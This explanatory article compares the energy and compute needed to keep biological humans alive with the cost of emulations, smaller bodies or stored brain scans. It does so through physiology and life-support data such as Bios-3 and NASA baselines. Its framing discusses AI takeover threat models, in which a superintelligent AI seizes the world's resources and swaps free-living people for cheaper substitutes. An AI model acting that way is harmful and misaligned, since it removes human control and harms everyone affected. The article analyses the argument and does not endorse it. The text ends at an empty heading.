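# The compute and energy cost of emulated or miniaturized humans compared with biological humans

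## The argument that an AI would choose a cheap substitute, and what has to be compared

An emulated human is a computer model of a human brain that works the way the brain does. A miniaturized human is a living person with a body small enough to need less food, air and room. Comparing the energy and computing either would need with what an ordinary person needs requires physiology, neuroscience and the physics of computers. Nobody can measure this yet, because nobody has emulated a human brain or bred people to need fewer resources.

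The question comes up mostly in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect AI systems to become far more capable than humans, take control of the world's resources, and pursue aims their developers never intended. A common hope is that such an AI would still care about people a little, and that even a small share of its resources would be plenty for them. The opposing argument is that an AI with a weak preference for humans would satisfy it with whatever fits its concept of a human and takes the fewest resources, which is probably not a person living freely on Earth.

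The fullest source for the argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In the book's online supplement, under *Resources for Chapter 5*, they name two points as central to their answers to hopeful readers: that AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount, and that humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem".

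### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky and Soares argue through parables and examples and do not number their premises. Put in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. An AI controls most of the available resources and has many preferences. One of them, a weak one, is that humans exist or do well.
2. The preference is strong enough for the AI to spend something on it, though only a sliver of what it has.
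3. The AI's concept of a human covers more than one kind of thing. A person walking about on Earth fits, and so might a person in a sealed habitat or a digital copy of a brain.
4. Some of the other things that fit cost much less than a person walking about on Earth.
5. Whatever the AI saves, it can spend on its other preferences, or on more of the same.
6. So the AI picks the cheapest thing that fits, and people living freely on Earth lose their place to it.

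Step 4 depends on compute and energy use, so it can be checked with arithmetic. The first three steps are harder to settle because they concern the psychology of a machine that nobody has built. Step 5 also depends partly on arithmetic, because a real saving may be too small to matter.

The supplement's *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* states the cost step most plainly. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that loves symmetry, and grant for the sake of argument that its odd notion of symmetry ranks humans very highly. But letting people run around, they write, is "not the cheapest way to keep them alive and symmetrical". The AI could get more symmetry from the same resources by cloning the most symmetrical person alive and packing the clones into something like a farm. They compare this to how people treat hens. Humanity has no cheaper way to make eggs, so farms whose managers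 cared mainly about the egg count put hens in miserable conditions and bred them to lay faster. Cows may fare even worse once people can make beef without them.

That example doesn't prove the full argument, because a love of symmetry is not a preference about humans. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that an AI which specifically cared about people's welfare would be a different case. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* discusses that case. It supposes that an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to it, then lists ways for this to go wrong. The AI might decide that nearly all life forms count equally as people, and build a paradise for nematodes. Or it might decide that it "can't spare all that much physical matter for humans", digitize everyone's brain, put the digital brains in a simulated environment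 and leave them alone. In that scenario, the first digital humans to master the environment rule it as dictators until the stars die out.

Yudkowsky and Soares write of this list, "These are, of course, examples. They aren't predictions." They expect that no AI will start down such a path, and that if one did, the result would be stranger than anything they describe. The digitized humans illustrate how loosely a slight preference constrains what an AI does. Yudkowsky and Soares give no figures for the saving.

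### Cheaper, or merely better

Saving resources is only one reason an AI might replace people. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that conservationists would happily edit nature. Given the technology, many people would stop the screwworm fly from eating its hosts alive. An AI with an urge to preserve humanity might likewise keep a new breed of humans with music or loneliness edited out, even if they needed as many resources as we do.

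Soares similarly argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that people are safe if the AI enjoys having them around more than it would enjoy "whatever plethora of puppets it could build" from the same atoms. In a later debate, he argued more generally that an AI may never use even a millionth of its resources for something it slightly wants if it could use them for a nearby alternative it prefers. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he does not count an "optimized" facsimile of humanity as the AI sparing anyone.

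Comparing resource use can only partly settle whether an AI would choose a substitute for living people. The AI might choose one because it gives the same satisfaction with fewer resources, or because it gives more satisfaction with the same resources. If emulations turned out to need more resources than living people, the first reason would no longer apply to them, but the second still could.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who debated this with Soares at length, argues that people who care about cows care, a little, about the actual cows getting what they want, and would not be content with improved cow-shaped objects. If an AI cared slightly about humans in the same way, no substitute would satisfy it, and the argument would fail at step 3 regardless of how many resources each option required. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano adds that sparing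 humanity would take so few resources that even tiny preferences for or against doing so would outweigh the resources gained by killing everyone.

### The candidates

The table below lists seven things that some AI might count as a human, or as humanity's continued existence. Upkeep means the continuous power needed to keep one of them alive or running.

| Candidate | What it is | What its upkeep pays for |
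|---|---|---|
| A person on Earth | A biological human living much as people do now | Food, plus the sunlight, climate and living things that the planet supplies |
| A person in a shelter | A biological human in a sealed habitat, perhaps after industry has ruined the planet's surface | Food, air, water, light and temperature control |
| A smaller person | A biological human with a reduced body | The same supplies in smaller amounts |
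| A detailed emulation | A computer model of a brain that includes much of its biology, such as the separate parts of each neuron | Electricity for computing and cooling, and for a simulated body and surroundings |
| A crude emulation | A model of the same brain with much simpler neurons | The same, with fewer operations |
| An imitation | A program that behaves like a person without a brain's workings inside | Electricity for whatever program does the job |
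| A stored scan | A record of a brain that no computer is running | Almost nothing beyond keeping the record intact |

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ranks three of these by the resources they would take. Preserving the Earth would take the most, keeping physical humans alive in shelters less, and keeping them only as uploads (emulations made from scans of particular people's brains) the least. He guesses that preserving the Earth would take under a billionth of an AI's long-run resources, and uploads perhaps a trillionth. This ranking is plausible for an AI with very advanced computers, but it would be wrong if the hardware were inefficient enough, because a detailed emulation could use far more power than the person it replaced.

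The comparison also depends on what is counted in the energy needed to keep a person alive. If the AI worries that people will build a rival to it, it will want guards, and their energy use could be included. One commenter under Soares's post estimates that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with the person's own metabolism. This may be right, but it assumes that a superintelligent mind can run on roughly the power of a human body. That assumption also makes it much more plausible that emulations would need little energy.

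### Emulation and imitation

The distinction between an emulation and an imitation comes from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the first detailed roadmap for copying a brain into a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts their distinction and states it precisely. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. Neuroscientists also use "simulation" for any computer model of neurons, so "imitation" is a safer word for a program that copies only the behaviour.

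Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can write convincingly in the diarist's style, with the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would recall the memory or report that there was none. Better modelling of the text would not close this gap, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

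Any estimate of cost depends heavily on the chosen level of biological detail, called fidelity. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on seven scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, and how finely the model divides time. On the scale for neurons, a modeller can treat each cell as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires, or divide it into compartments with their own electrical behaviour. Higher fidelity requires more arithmetic for every second of brain activity, and nobody knows how much detail a faithful copy of a person requires.

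### The units

A joule is about the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre. A watt is one joule per second. An LED bulb draws around ten watts and an electric kettle two or three thousand.

Computing speed has its own unit, the FLOP/s, which stands for floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A diner who works out a tip on a napkin in ten seconds, with a single multiplication, is running at a tenth of a FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues put a mouse brain, modelled with fairly simple neurons, at around 0.1 petaFLOP/s, which is 10^14 operations every second. The mouse is ahead of the diner by fifteen orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. (A car at 50 kilometres an hour is one order of magnitude faster than a person walking at five.)

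Hardware efficiency connects the two sets of units. It is the number of operations a computer gets out of each joule, and it works like a car's kilometres per litre. With it, anyone can turn an estimate of a brain's computing needs into an electricity bill:

power in watts = operations per second ÷ operations per joule

If a computer performs 10^12 operations per joule, emulating a mouse brain at 10^14 operations per second takes 10^14 ÷ 10^12 = 100 watts. That is as much power as a living human uses, according to *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024). A computer a thousand times more efficient would need a tenth of a watt to emulate the mouse.

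The upkeep ratio is the upkeep of a biological person divided by that of the substitute. If the person uses 100 watts and the substitute uses 1, the ratio is 100, or two orders of magnitude. If the substitute uses 1,000 watts, the ratio is 0.1. A ratio below 1 means the substitute takes more to sustain than the person.

### Why watts per person, and what they miss

Power is the natural unit for the comparison because food and computation can both be measured as energy, and because upkeep never stops. Energy that the AI spends only once adds less to the average power as the years go by. If scanning a brain took a trillion joules, for instance, it would add about 32 watts averaged over a thousand years of running the upload, and about 0.03 watts over a million years. Watts per person also show how many people a given supply of energy can support. Yudkowsky uses them this way to calculate a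 total of 800 gigawatts for the whole of humanity "without even compressing" it, which is a fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

Comparing watts alone leaves out, among other things, the matter each candidate requires, and matter is what the AI in the well-known passage about digitized humans is short of. A candidate's need for matter can differ from its need for energy. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain takes one to two terabytes of memory. A recent graphics chip is fast enough for the arithmetic but holds only 288 gigabytes, so the emulator would need four to seven chips just for their memory. In the extreme case, a stored scan takes up some matter but draws almost no power. On watts alone it beats every other candidate, and the only objection is that an AI might not regard a file that nobody runs as a human.

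Delay is harder to include in the comparison. If an AI wants to spread through space, waiting permanently puts more distant galaxies out of its reach, because the universe is expanding. Greenblatt thinks this is the main loss from keeping people alive, and that the delay would probably be less than a month while the AI gets everyone into shelters. Uploading involves a similar delay, because the AI has to gather people and scan them.

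Estimates of the cost gap depend on which costs are compared, as a disagreement in the comments on Greenblatt's notes shows. Greenblatt had once guessed that keeping people physically alive might be zero to three orders of magnitude more expensive than making uploads. A commenter found a gap of only three orders of magnitude "really implausible", but admitted to not having done a calculation. They could both be right, because Greenblatt's reply was about delay, which is much the same either way, while the commenter was comparing the cost of keeping people alive for generations with the cost of storing them without running them.

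The compute and energy a substitute needs are also separate from whether it is conscious, whether it is the same person as the one it copies, and whether it counts as human. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their report. Greenblatt counts uploading as survival for people who consent to it, or would be fine with it on reflection, and as death for everyone else. An AI need not share that view or any other human view. It might accept an imitation with no inner life, or reject even a perfect emulation because it has no biological body.

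## What it takes to keep a biological human alive

The energy needed to keep a person alive depends on what is counted. Giving someone a home and a doctor takes several times as much energy as feeding them, and keeping a living planet around them takes about two hundred thousand times as much as feeding them. Two people can therefore disagree widely about how much energy a human needs because they are counting different things. The two main unit conversions are 1,000 kilocalories a day to about 48 watts, and one gigajoule (a billion joules) a year to about 32 watts.

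### Brain and body

An adult brain uses about 400 kilocalories a day, or about 19 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. It is about 2% of the body's mass but uses 20 to 25% of its energy. That share is high for an animal. *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism* puts it at 13% in monkeys and 8% in mice.

Oxygen intake provides a check on estimates of the body's power use, because burning food releases about 20 joules per millilitre of oxygen. A resting 70-kilogram adult takes in 250 millilitres a minute, of which the brain uses 49, according to *Synapses*. That is about 83 watts for the whole body and 16 for the brain.

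People do not rest all day, so their average whole-body power is higher than the resting figure. Yudkowsky used 100 watts in 2024, and he and Soares use it again in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* That is about 2,070 kilocalories a day, which is about right as an average over everyone alive, including children. Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues (2020), in *Providing decent living with minimum energy*, assume that people need 2,000 to 2,150 kilocalories a day (97 to 104 watts), depending on the age mix of their country.

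Astronauts need more, mostly because they are large adults who exercise. NASA's *Life Support Baseline Values and Assumptions Document* (2018) uses a standard 82-kilogram man who gives off 88 watts asleep and 139 awake. With half an hour of hard exercise, his daily total is 12,000 kilojoules, an average of 139 watts. For a longer exercise routine, NASA calculates 104 watts for a crew member at the small end of its range and 189 for one at the large end, so body size alone can change average power by nearly a factor of two. These figures exclude the one-time energy use of raising the person to adulthood.

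### Getting the food to the plate

The 100 watts is only the energy in the food. Making fertiliser, driving tractors, and processing, shipping, chilling and cooking the food take more. Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues model an efficient world in 2050 in which producing and supplying food takes about 3 kilojoules for every kilocalorie eaten, which is less than the 4.2 kilojoules in the food itself. Cooking and refrigeration bring this to about 3 gigajoules per person a year, or 95 watts. Feeding a person well would then take roughly 200 watts, including the energy in the food.

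The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated in 2011 that the world's food system used about 95 exajoules a year, some 30% of the energy the world consumed. Split among the seven billion people alive then, that is around 430 watts each, or more than four joules for every joule a person needs to eat. Meat and waste account for part of this, and an AI that wanted only to keep bodies fed would have no reason to produce meat or waste food.

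### A decent life

A decent material life requires more than food. Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues estimated the energy it would take by listing what a person needs, setting an amount for each item, and multiplying that amount by the energy needed to provide it with the most efficient technology available. The list includes 15 square metres of living space per person in a household of four, 50 litres of water a day, 20 of them heated, and 4 kilograms of new clothes a year. It also includes a phone for everyone over ten, a laptop for each household, schools, hospitals, and 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres of travel per person a year, depending on where they live.

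"Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy" (2020) estimates that a decent standard of living in 2050 would take between 13 and 18.4 gigajoules of final energy per person a year across 119 countries, with a global average of 15.3. Final energy is energy as it reaches the user, such as electricity at the socket or petrol in the tank. The average is equivalent to a continuous 485 watts, or just under 600 with the energy in food, which the paper's model leaves out.

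This result assumes austere consumption and the replacement of practically all the world's buildings with very well insulated ones. The average rises to about 24 gigajoules a year with somewhat more generous consumption, to 26 with less advanced technology, and to about 40, or 1,270 watts, with both. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues also warn that models built up from a list tend to underestimate the total, because it is easier to forget something essential than to count it twice.

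A later version, *Energy requirements for securing wellbeing in Switzerland* (Millward-Hopkins, Fisch-Romito and colleagues, 2025), added some of the missing items: furniture, cleaning products, public buildings, and services such as administration and research. These make up about 14% of the new total. The paper estimates that a decent life in Switzerland takes 37 gigajoules per person a year with 2020 technology (1,170 watts) and 19.5 with 2050 technology (620 watts). The average Swiss resident's actual energy footprint in 2019, including energy used abroad to make imports, was 147 gigajoules (about 4.7 kilowatts). According to the same paper, published estimates as a group range from roughly 10 to 30 gigajoules a year (300 to 950 watts).

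*Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living* is both the title and the main point of a 2022 follow-up. An AI could avoid that extra energy use by handing out equal rations, but the energy models cannot show whether people on those rations would be living decently.

About 500 watts per person is a reasonable figure in this comparison for people living well. Assumptions that seem very optimistic for human governments are mild for an AI that has surpassed all human engineering, so it could need less energy to provide the same homes, journeys and hospitals. The material requirements are less modest. Vélez-Henao and Pauliuk (2023), in *Material Requirements of Decent Living Standards*, estimate that a decent life takes about 6 tonnes of materials per person a year, with a range of 3 to 14, and a standing stock of about 43 tonnes in buildings, vehicles and the industries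 that support them.

### The lives people lead now

Average energy use today is well above the decent minimum, though billions of people still fall short of it in some way. Historical figures are usually for primary energy, which includes the energy later lost in power stations and refineries. According to estimates collected by Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, foragers in the late Old Stone Age each used about 5 gigajoules a year (160 watts), nearly all of it as food and firewood. The world average was over 20 gigajoules per person (about 630 watts) by 1850 and about 80 gigajoules (2.5 kilowatts) by 2019. The US Energy Information Administration's figures for 2023 come to about 290 gigajoules per American, or a little over 9 kilowatts.

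The average American's energy supply is therefore about ninety times what their body uses. The energy needed to let people go on living as they do now would vary by a factor of about four, depending on whether they live like Americans or like the world average.

### What sealed habitats have needed

The Earth supplies air, a water cycle and sunlight on the fields for free, but in a sealed shelter someone has to provide all three. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* (Ellery, 2021) gives one person's daily intake as 641 grams of dry food, 3.2 kilograms of water and 806 grams of oxygen. NASA's 2018 document gives almost the same figure for oxygen, 0.82 kilograms, and puts carbon dioxide output at 1.04 kilograms. Washing, laundry and flushing take about another 26 kilograms of water a day, but a shelter can clean and reuse it.

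Of these needs, oxygen is the one with a clear energy requirement. A machine can make it by splitting water, which takes 285.8 kilojoules for each mole of hydrogen released, according to Ellery. Making 0.82 kilograms of oxygen a day this way takes about 170 watts even with no losses, which is more than the person's metabolism uses. The International Space Station already makes oxygen this way and recycles 70 to 80% of its oxygen and water, but its food comes from Earth.

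Growing the food inside is much harder. *Bios-3* (Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky, 1997) describes the best-known attempt, in which crews of two or three lived in an underground steel box in Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, for up to six months at a time between 1972 and 1984. The box had the floor area of a large flat. In its final layout, one of its four rooms housed the crew and the other three held 63 square metres of wheat, sedge nuts and vegetables. The plants and machinery recycled all the air and water. Recycling cut the supplies each person needed from 13 kilograms a day to 0.6, and the crew members stayed within 830 grams of their starting weights.

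Accounts differ on how much of the food was grown inside. *Creation of Closed Ecological Life Support Systems* (Gitelson and Lisovsky, 2008) gives 93%, *Agriculture for Space* (Wheeler, 2017) gives up to 70%, and the supply figures in the 1997 article imply about 77% by dry weight. These figures may refer to different experiments, since crops provided only about a fifth of the calories during the first two months of the first experiment. The builders hardly considered a vegetarian crew, on the grounds that Siberians must have meat. Meat was always brought in through the airlock, because raising animals inside would have required a considerably larger system.

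Bios-3 drew about 400 kilowatts, nearly all of it for lamps, from a hydroelectric plant on the Yenisei river. That is about 130 kilowatts per person with a crew of three and 200 with a crew of two, over a thousand times the power each person's body used.

Biosphere 2, the glass complex in Arizona that held eight people from 1991 to 1993, needed an average of 700 kilowatts of power in addition to sunlight, with peaks of 1,500, according to Ellery. The average is nearly 90 kilowatts per person. The complex covered 12,700 square metres, including a small rainforest, a savanna and an ocean, and sunlight on that area averages around 3 megawatts, or another 380 kilowatts per person. Even so, the crew members lost around 10 kilograms each early on. Oxygen levels also fell, because decaying matter used up oxygen and the concrete absorbed some of the carbon dioxide that plants would have turned back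 into oxygen. Biosphere 2 suggests that a small ecosystem needs far more energy per person than a small farm and supports people less well.

Other projects have refined the figures for land. In *Space Crop Production as a Component of BLiSS*, Massa, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimate from the Soviet, American and Chinese work that about 20 square metres of well-lit plants can supply one person's oxygen and about 50 can supply 2,500 kilocalories a day. Wheeler reports that Japan's closed facility used 150 square metres to provide a nearly complete diet for two people and two goats. These systems have little spare capacity, and the size of the crew's bodies matters. According to *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space*, 69 square metres of crops in China's Lunar Palace absorbed carbon dioxide as fast as one man and two women produced it, but not as fast as three men did.

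### Why food grown under lamps is so expensive

Bios-3 used a lot of power because its lamps and plants were both inefficient, and only lamps have improved much since. The loss at each step determines how much power a modern version would need.

Suppose a person eats 2,500 kilocalories a day, or 121 watts. In one set of Bios-3 harvests that Gitelson and Lisovsky record, about 47% of the dry plant matter was edible (681 of every 1,442 grams). At that ratio, the crops have to store energy in plant matter at a rate of 121 ÷ 0.47 = 257 watts. Wheeler reports that the crops turned an estimated 7 to 9% of the usable light falling on them (the wavelengths that drive photosynthesis) into plant matter. At 8%, they need 257 ÷ 0.08 ≈ 3,200 watts of usable light.

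Salisbury and colleagues give a much higher planning figure, 8.5 kilowatts of usable light on 56 square metres, for a system that grows all of one person's food. Animal products probably explain part of the difference, because feeding crops to animals can waste 90% of the energy. Poorer harvests may explain more of it. In a two-month test that Wheeler describes, only 37 of 117 kilograms of dry plant matter were edible.

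The light levels reported for Bios-3 imply that only about 13 of the 400 kilowatts the facility drew reached the crops as usable light. NASA's crop chamber at Kennedy Space Center was more efficient, but still not very efficient. NASA slides show that it lit 20 square metres with 96 lamps of 400 watts each. At that rate, the 50 square metres that feed one person would need 96 kilowatts of lamps, before any cooling. Good modern LED lights turn about two thirds of their electricity into usable light. With them, one person's crops would need between 5 and 13 kilowatts, or perhaps 15 with cooling and pumps.

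So photosynthesis under good lamps multiplies the energy needed for food by between 40 and 100. Engineering studies of space settlements give a wider range. *Space Farm Electrical Requirements* estimates worst-case needs from 1 kilowatt per person in a very early settlement to 117 kilowatts in one with fully developed food farms, and finds that moving fluids is the main driver of energy use in most of its scenarios.

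Growing crops in direct sunlight avoids most of the energy use of lamps. A little under half of the energy in sunlight is at wavelengths plants can use, so 3.2 to 8.5 kilowatts of usable light takes about 7 to 19 kilowatts of sunlight. Producing the same light with solar panels and LEDs would take several times more sunlight. An AI trying to save energy in an orbital shelter would therefore light the crops through windows.

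### Food without plants

A factory might make food much more efficiently than plants do. The body turns food and oxygen into carbon dioxide and water, and a factory could run the same reaction backwards. It would split water into hydrogen and oxygen, then combine the hydrogen with the carbon dioxide people breathe out to make sugars and fats, directly or through bacteria that live on hydrogen. Companies already sell protein from such bacteria, though nobody seems to have lived entirely on food made this way.

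For a diet of carbohydrate, splitting enough water to supply a person's oxygen releases exactly enough hydrogen to rebuild the person's food, if none is wasted. The same energy input therefore supplies both oxygen and food, and in principle it could be close to the energy the person's metabolism uses. Real processes would lose a good deal of energy. A factory that turned a fifth of its electricity into edible energy would need about 600 watts to supply 2,500 kilocalories a day, and one that turned half would need about 240 watts.

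Growing crops under LEDs takes 5 to 15 kilowatts per person. Synthetic food would cut a shelter's energy use by a factor of ten or more. A sheltered person might then need around a kilowatt, including lights, ventilation and water treatment. That figure is a guess, but it matters for the cheapest-satisfier argument because figures from Bios-3 would overstate the energy an AI with good chemistry needs to keep a biological person alive by a factor of a hundred.

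### Land and the rest of the living world

Farming on Earth uses sunlight over a large area instead of lamps over a small one. The Food and Agriculture Organization counts about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, or roughly 2,000 square metres per person. That is forty times the area that Massa and colleagues allow for a well-lit crop chamber, partly because fields go through nights, winters and droughts, and much of what they grow goes to animals. At a typical average of 200 watts per square metre, each person's share receives about 400 kilowatts of sunlight and produces some 100 watts of food.

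Ecological footprint accounts try to add up all the land that people's consumption requires, measured in hectares of average productivity. Recent figures from the Global Footprint Network put the footprint at about 2.6 of these hectares per person, while the Earth has about 1.5 per person available. More than half of the footprint is the forest that would be needed to absorb carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, so an AI with clean energy could supply the same lives with much less land.

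Helmut Haberl and colleagues estimated in 2007 that humans appropriate about 24% of the plant growth that would occur on land without them, leaving the rest to feed other species. Roughly half of the 24% was harvested, and most of the remainder was growth lost because people had replaced forests and grasslands with less productive fields, or with roads and buildings.

Land plants add around 60 billion tonnes of carbon a year, storing chemical energy at a rate of roughly 70 trillion watts. That is about 9 kilowatts for each of 8 billion people, or about what an average American uses in fuel and electricity. An AI would need far more than 9 kilowatts per person to keep the living Earth going, because plants store only a tiny part of the sunlight that keeps the planet warm and wet enough for them to grow.

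### All the sunlight the Earth receives

Yudkowsky and Soares note that the Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so the Earth receives 1.7 × 10^17 watts, or a little over 20 megawatts for each of 8 billion people. Clouds, ice and air reflect about 30% of this light back into space. The rest warms the land and oceans and drives the winds and rain.

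This figure could not be much lower. Dimming the Sun by about 2% would cool the planet roughly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm it. An AI might make up for some lost light with greenhouse gases, but it could not take most of the sunlight and leave the biosphere as it was.

Letting sunlight reach the Earth would also take some engineering. An AI that surrounded the Sun with a swarm of solar collectors would need to leave a gap that followed the Earth around its orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such a gap would not stay in place by itself, because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does. They add that heat from the collectors would cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. They think the AI could probably solve both problems, with effort.

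The sunlight that sustains the living Earth comes to 20 megawatts per person, but the total hardly depends on the number of people. With 8 million inhabitants instead of 8 billion, the planet would need the same sunlight, and each person's share would be 20 gigawatts. The smaller requirements, such as food, do scale with population, so half as many people need half as much. It makes more sense to treat the living Earth as one large fixed energy requirement, which an AI either meets or does not.

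### Which figure goes with which promise

The table lists the levels of energy use in order. Its figures mix final energy, primary energy and sunlight, so differences of less than a factor of two or three mean little.

| What the AI keeps going | Watts per person | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A brain | 20 | *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* |
| A body | 100; 139 for an astronaut | Yudkowsky and Soares; NASA, 2018 |
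| A body, plus the work of feeding it | 200 in an efficient 2050; about 530 with today's food system | Millward-Hopkins and colleagues, 2020; Food and Agriculture Organization, 2011 |
| A decent material life | 485 in an efficient 2050; 1,170 in Switzerland in 2020 | Millward-Hopkins and colleagues, 2020; Millward-Hopkins and colleagues, 2025 |
| Life as people live it now | 2,500 (world, 2019); over 9,000 (US, 2023) | Millward-Hopkins and colleagues, 2020; US Energy Information Administration |
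| A person in a shelter with crops under lamps | 5,000 to 15,000 with LEDs; 130,000 to 200,000 in Bios-3 | Calculated from Wheeler, 2017, and Salisbury and colleagues, 1997 |
| The living Earth | 20 million | Sunlight the Earth intercepts, divided by 8 billion |

A promise to keep human bodies fed would take a few hundred watts per person, which puts it near the top of the table. If an AI only wants humans to go on existing somewhere, an emulated or miniaturized human would have to use less power than this to be the more efficient choice. Yudkowsky and Soares give a lower figure of 800 gigawatts for all of humanity, or about 100 watts per person, because they count only the energy that bodies burn. Including the energy used to produce food would at least double it. This correction doesn't weaken their argument, because they hold that an AI without the right preference would not devote even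 800 gigawatts to keeping humans alive.

A person living well needs 500 watts to a few kilowatts, depending on how well the AI wants them to live and how good its technology is. This range also covers a comfortable shelter with synthetic food. Growing crops under lamps would raise it tenfold, but that would be necessary only if the AI wanted to grow vegetables far from sunlight.

The 20 megawatts applies only to a promise to preserve the living Earth, with its forests, oceans and weather. Many people would want that promise, and an AI that cared about humans as they are might well count the planet as part of what they care about. But 20 megawatts is not the power needed to keep humans alive, so an argument that compares the whole planet's sunlight with one computer's power draw is about ecosystems rather than people. Leaving the Earth in the sun also deprives an AI of energy only if the AI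 would otherwise collect that sunlight. An AI with no solar collectors in space would lose no energy, though it may still want the planet's surface and oceans for other things.

The power counted per person rises from 100 watts for the body alone to 20 million watts for each person's share of the sunlight the Earth receives. This is an increase of a little over five orders of magnitude, and the upkeep ratio rises with it. A substitute that draws one kilowatt uses ten times as much power as a body, but only about a ninth as much as an American uses and a twenty-thousandth of a person's share of sunlight.

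## Smaller bodies, and brains kept without bodies

An AI that wanted its humans to stay biological could still save energy by making them smaller, but it could not save much without also shrinking their brains.

### How power falls with body size

Small animals need less energy than large ones, but more for each kilogram. The biologist Max Kleiber worked out the relationship in the early 1930s. Kleiber's law says that a mammal's resting power in watts is roughly:

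resting power ≈ 3.4 × (mass in kilograms)^(3/4)

A cat with a hundred times the mass of a mouse therefore uses only about 32 times as much energy. For a 70-kilogram person, the law gives 3.4 × 24.2 ≈ 82 watts, almost exactly the figure calculated from oxygen intake. For a 7-kilogram person, who would be about 80 centimetres tall with adult proportions, it gives 3.4 × 4.3 ≈ 15 watts. Some biologists prefer an exponent of 2/3, which would raise the estimate for the smaller person to about 18 watts.

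An adult human brain alone uses 16 to 19 watts, so the 15 watts that Kleiber's law predicts for a 7-kilogram person would not power such a brain, let alone the rest of the body. The law describes typical mammals, whose brains use a much smaller share of their energy than ours do.

A better estimate treats the brain separately. If the brain uses 18 of the 82 watts, the rest of the body uses 64. By Kleiber's law, shrinking the rest of the body's mass tenfold cuts its 64 watts to about 11, for a total of 29 watts with the brain, still over a third of the original power. Even with no body, the brain would need at least 16 watts, so the saving could never exceed about five-fold. A five-fold saving would reduce Yudkowsky's 800 gigawatts for all of humanity to 160.

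Children are a real example of small bodies with large brains. A typical five-year-old weighs about 18 kilograms and has a brain close to adult size. Kleiber's law predicts 30 watts at rest for a body of that weight, but the formulas doctors use give about 44. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the brain uses about two thirds of a child's resting energy at around this age.

### What the neurons cost

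To get below the floor, an AI would have to give people fewer neurons or neurons that use less energy. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared glucose use with neuron counts in mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, yet the energy used per neuron varied by only 40% across the six species. The average was about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, or 0.29 watts.

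At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain need 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts. This is higher than most estimates, and the oxygen figures in the same paper come to about 18 watts. By either estimate, a brain's power use rises with its number of neurons. At the higher rate, an orangutan's brain, with an estimated 30 billion neurons, would use about 9 watts, and a baboon's, with 11 billion, about 3.

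The energy saved by removing neurons depends heavily on which ones are removed. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, holds about 80% of the brain's neurons, but Herculano-Houzel estimates that each neuron in the cerebral cortex uses 10 to 20 times as much energy as one in the cerebellum. On those figures, the cortex's 16 billion neurons use 12 watts and the cerebellum's nearly 70 billion use only about 3. Doctors in China reported in 2014 on a woman who had no cerebellum and could still walk and talk, though unsteadily. Engineering people without a cerebellum would save very little energy.

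Removing cortex saves more power, about 6 watts for half of it. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole cerebral hemisphere in children with severe epilepsy. Many of these children grow up able to talk and go to school, usually with weakness on one side of the body and some loss of vision.

Neurons that use less energy are a more speculative option. Signalling between cells accounts for 80 to 90% of the cortex's glucose use, so a neuron that used less energy would have to signal less, or more efficiently. Anaesthesia that makes a person unconscious cuts the brain's energy use by around 45%. Herculano-Houzel suggests that neurons already work close to the limit of the energy available to them, but her data cover only six species and don't show what an AI could do by redesigning the cell.

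Researchers disagree about whether energy use per neuron is fixed. Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, found that a brain's energy use grows as its volume to the power 0.86, and concluded that neurons in larger brains use more energy. Herculano-Houzel replies that this conclusion relies on a wrong assumption about how densely neurons are packed in different species. The dispute makes little difference here, because halving a human brain's volume would save about 45% of its energy by Karbowski's exponent, and 50% if energy use per neuron were fixed and the number of neurons fell in proportion to volume. By either rule, shrinking the brain saves proportionally more energy than shrinking the rest of the body. According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, a hundredfold difference in volume means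 a 50-fold difference in energy use for brains and a 31-fold difference for bodies.

### Proposals to make people smaller

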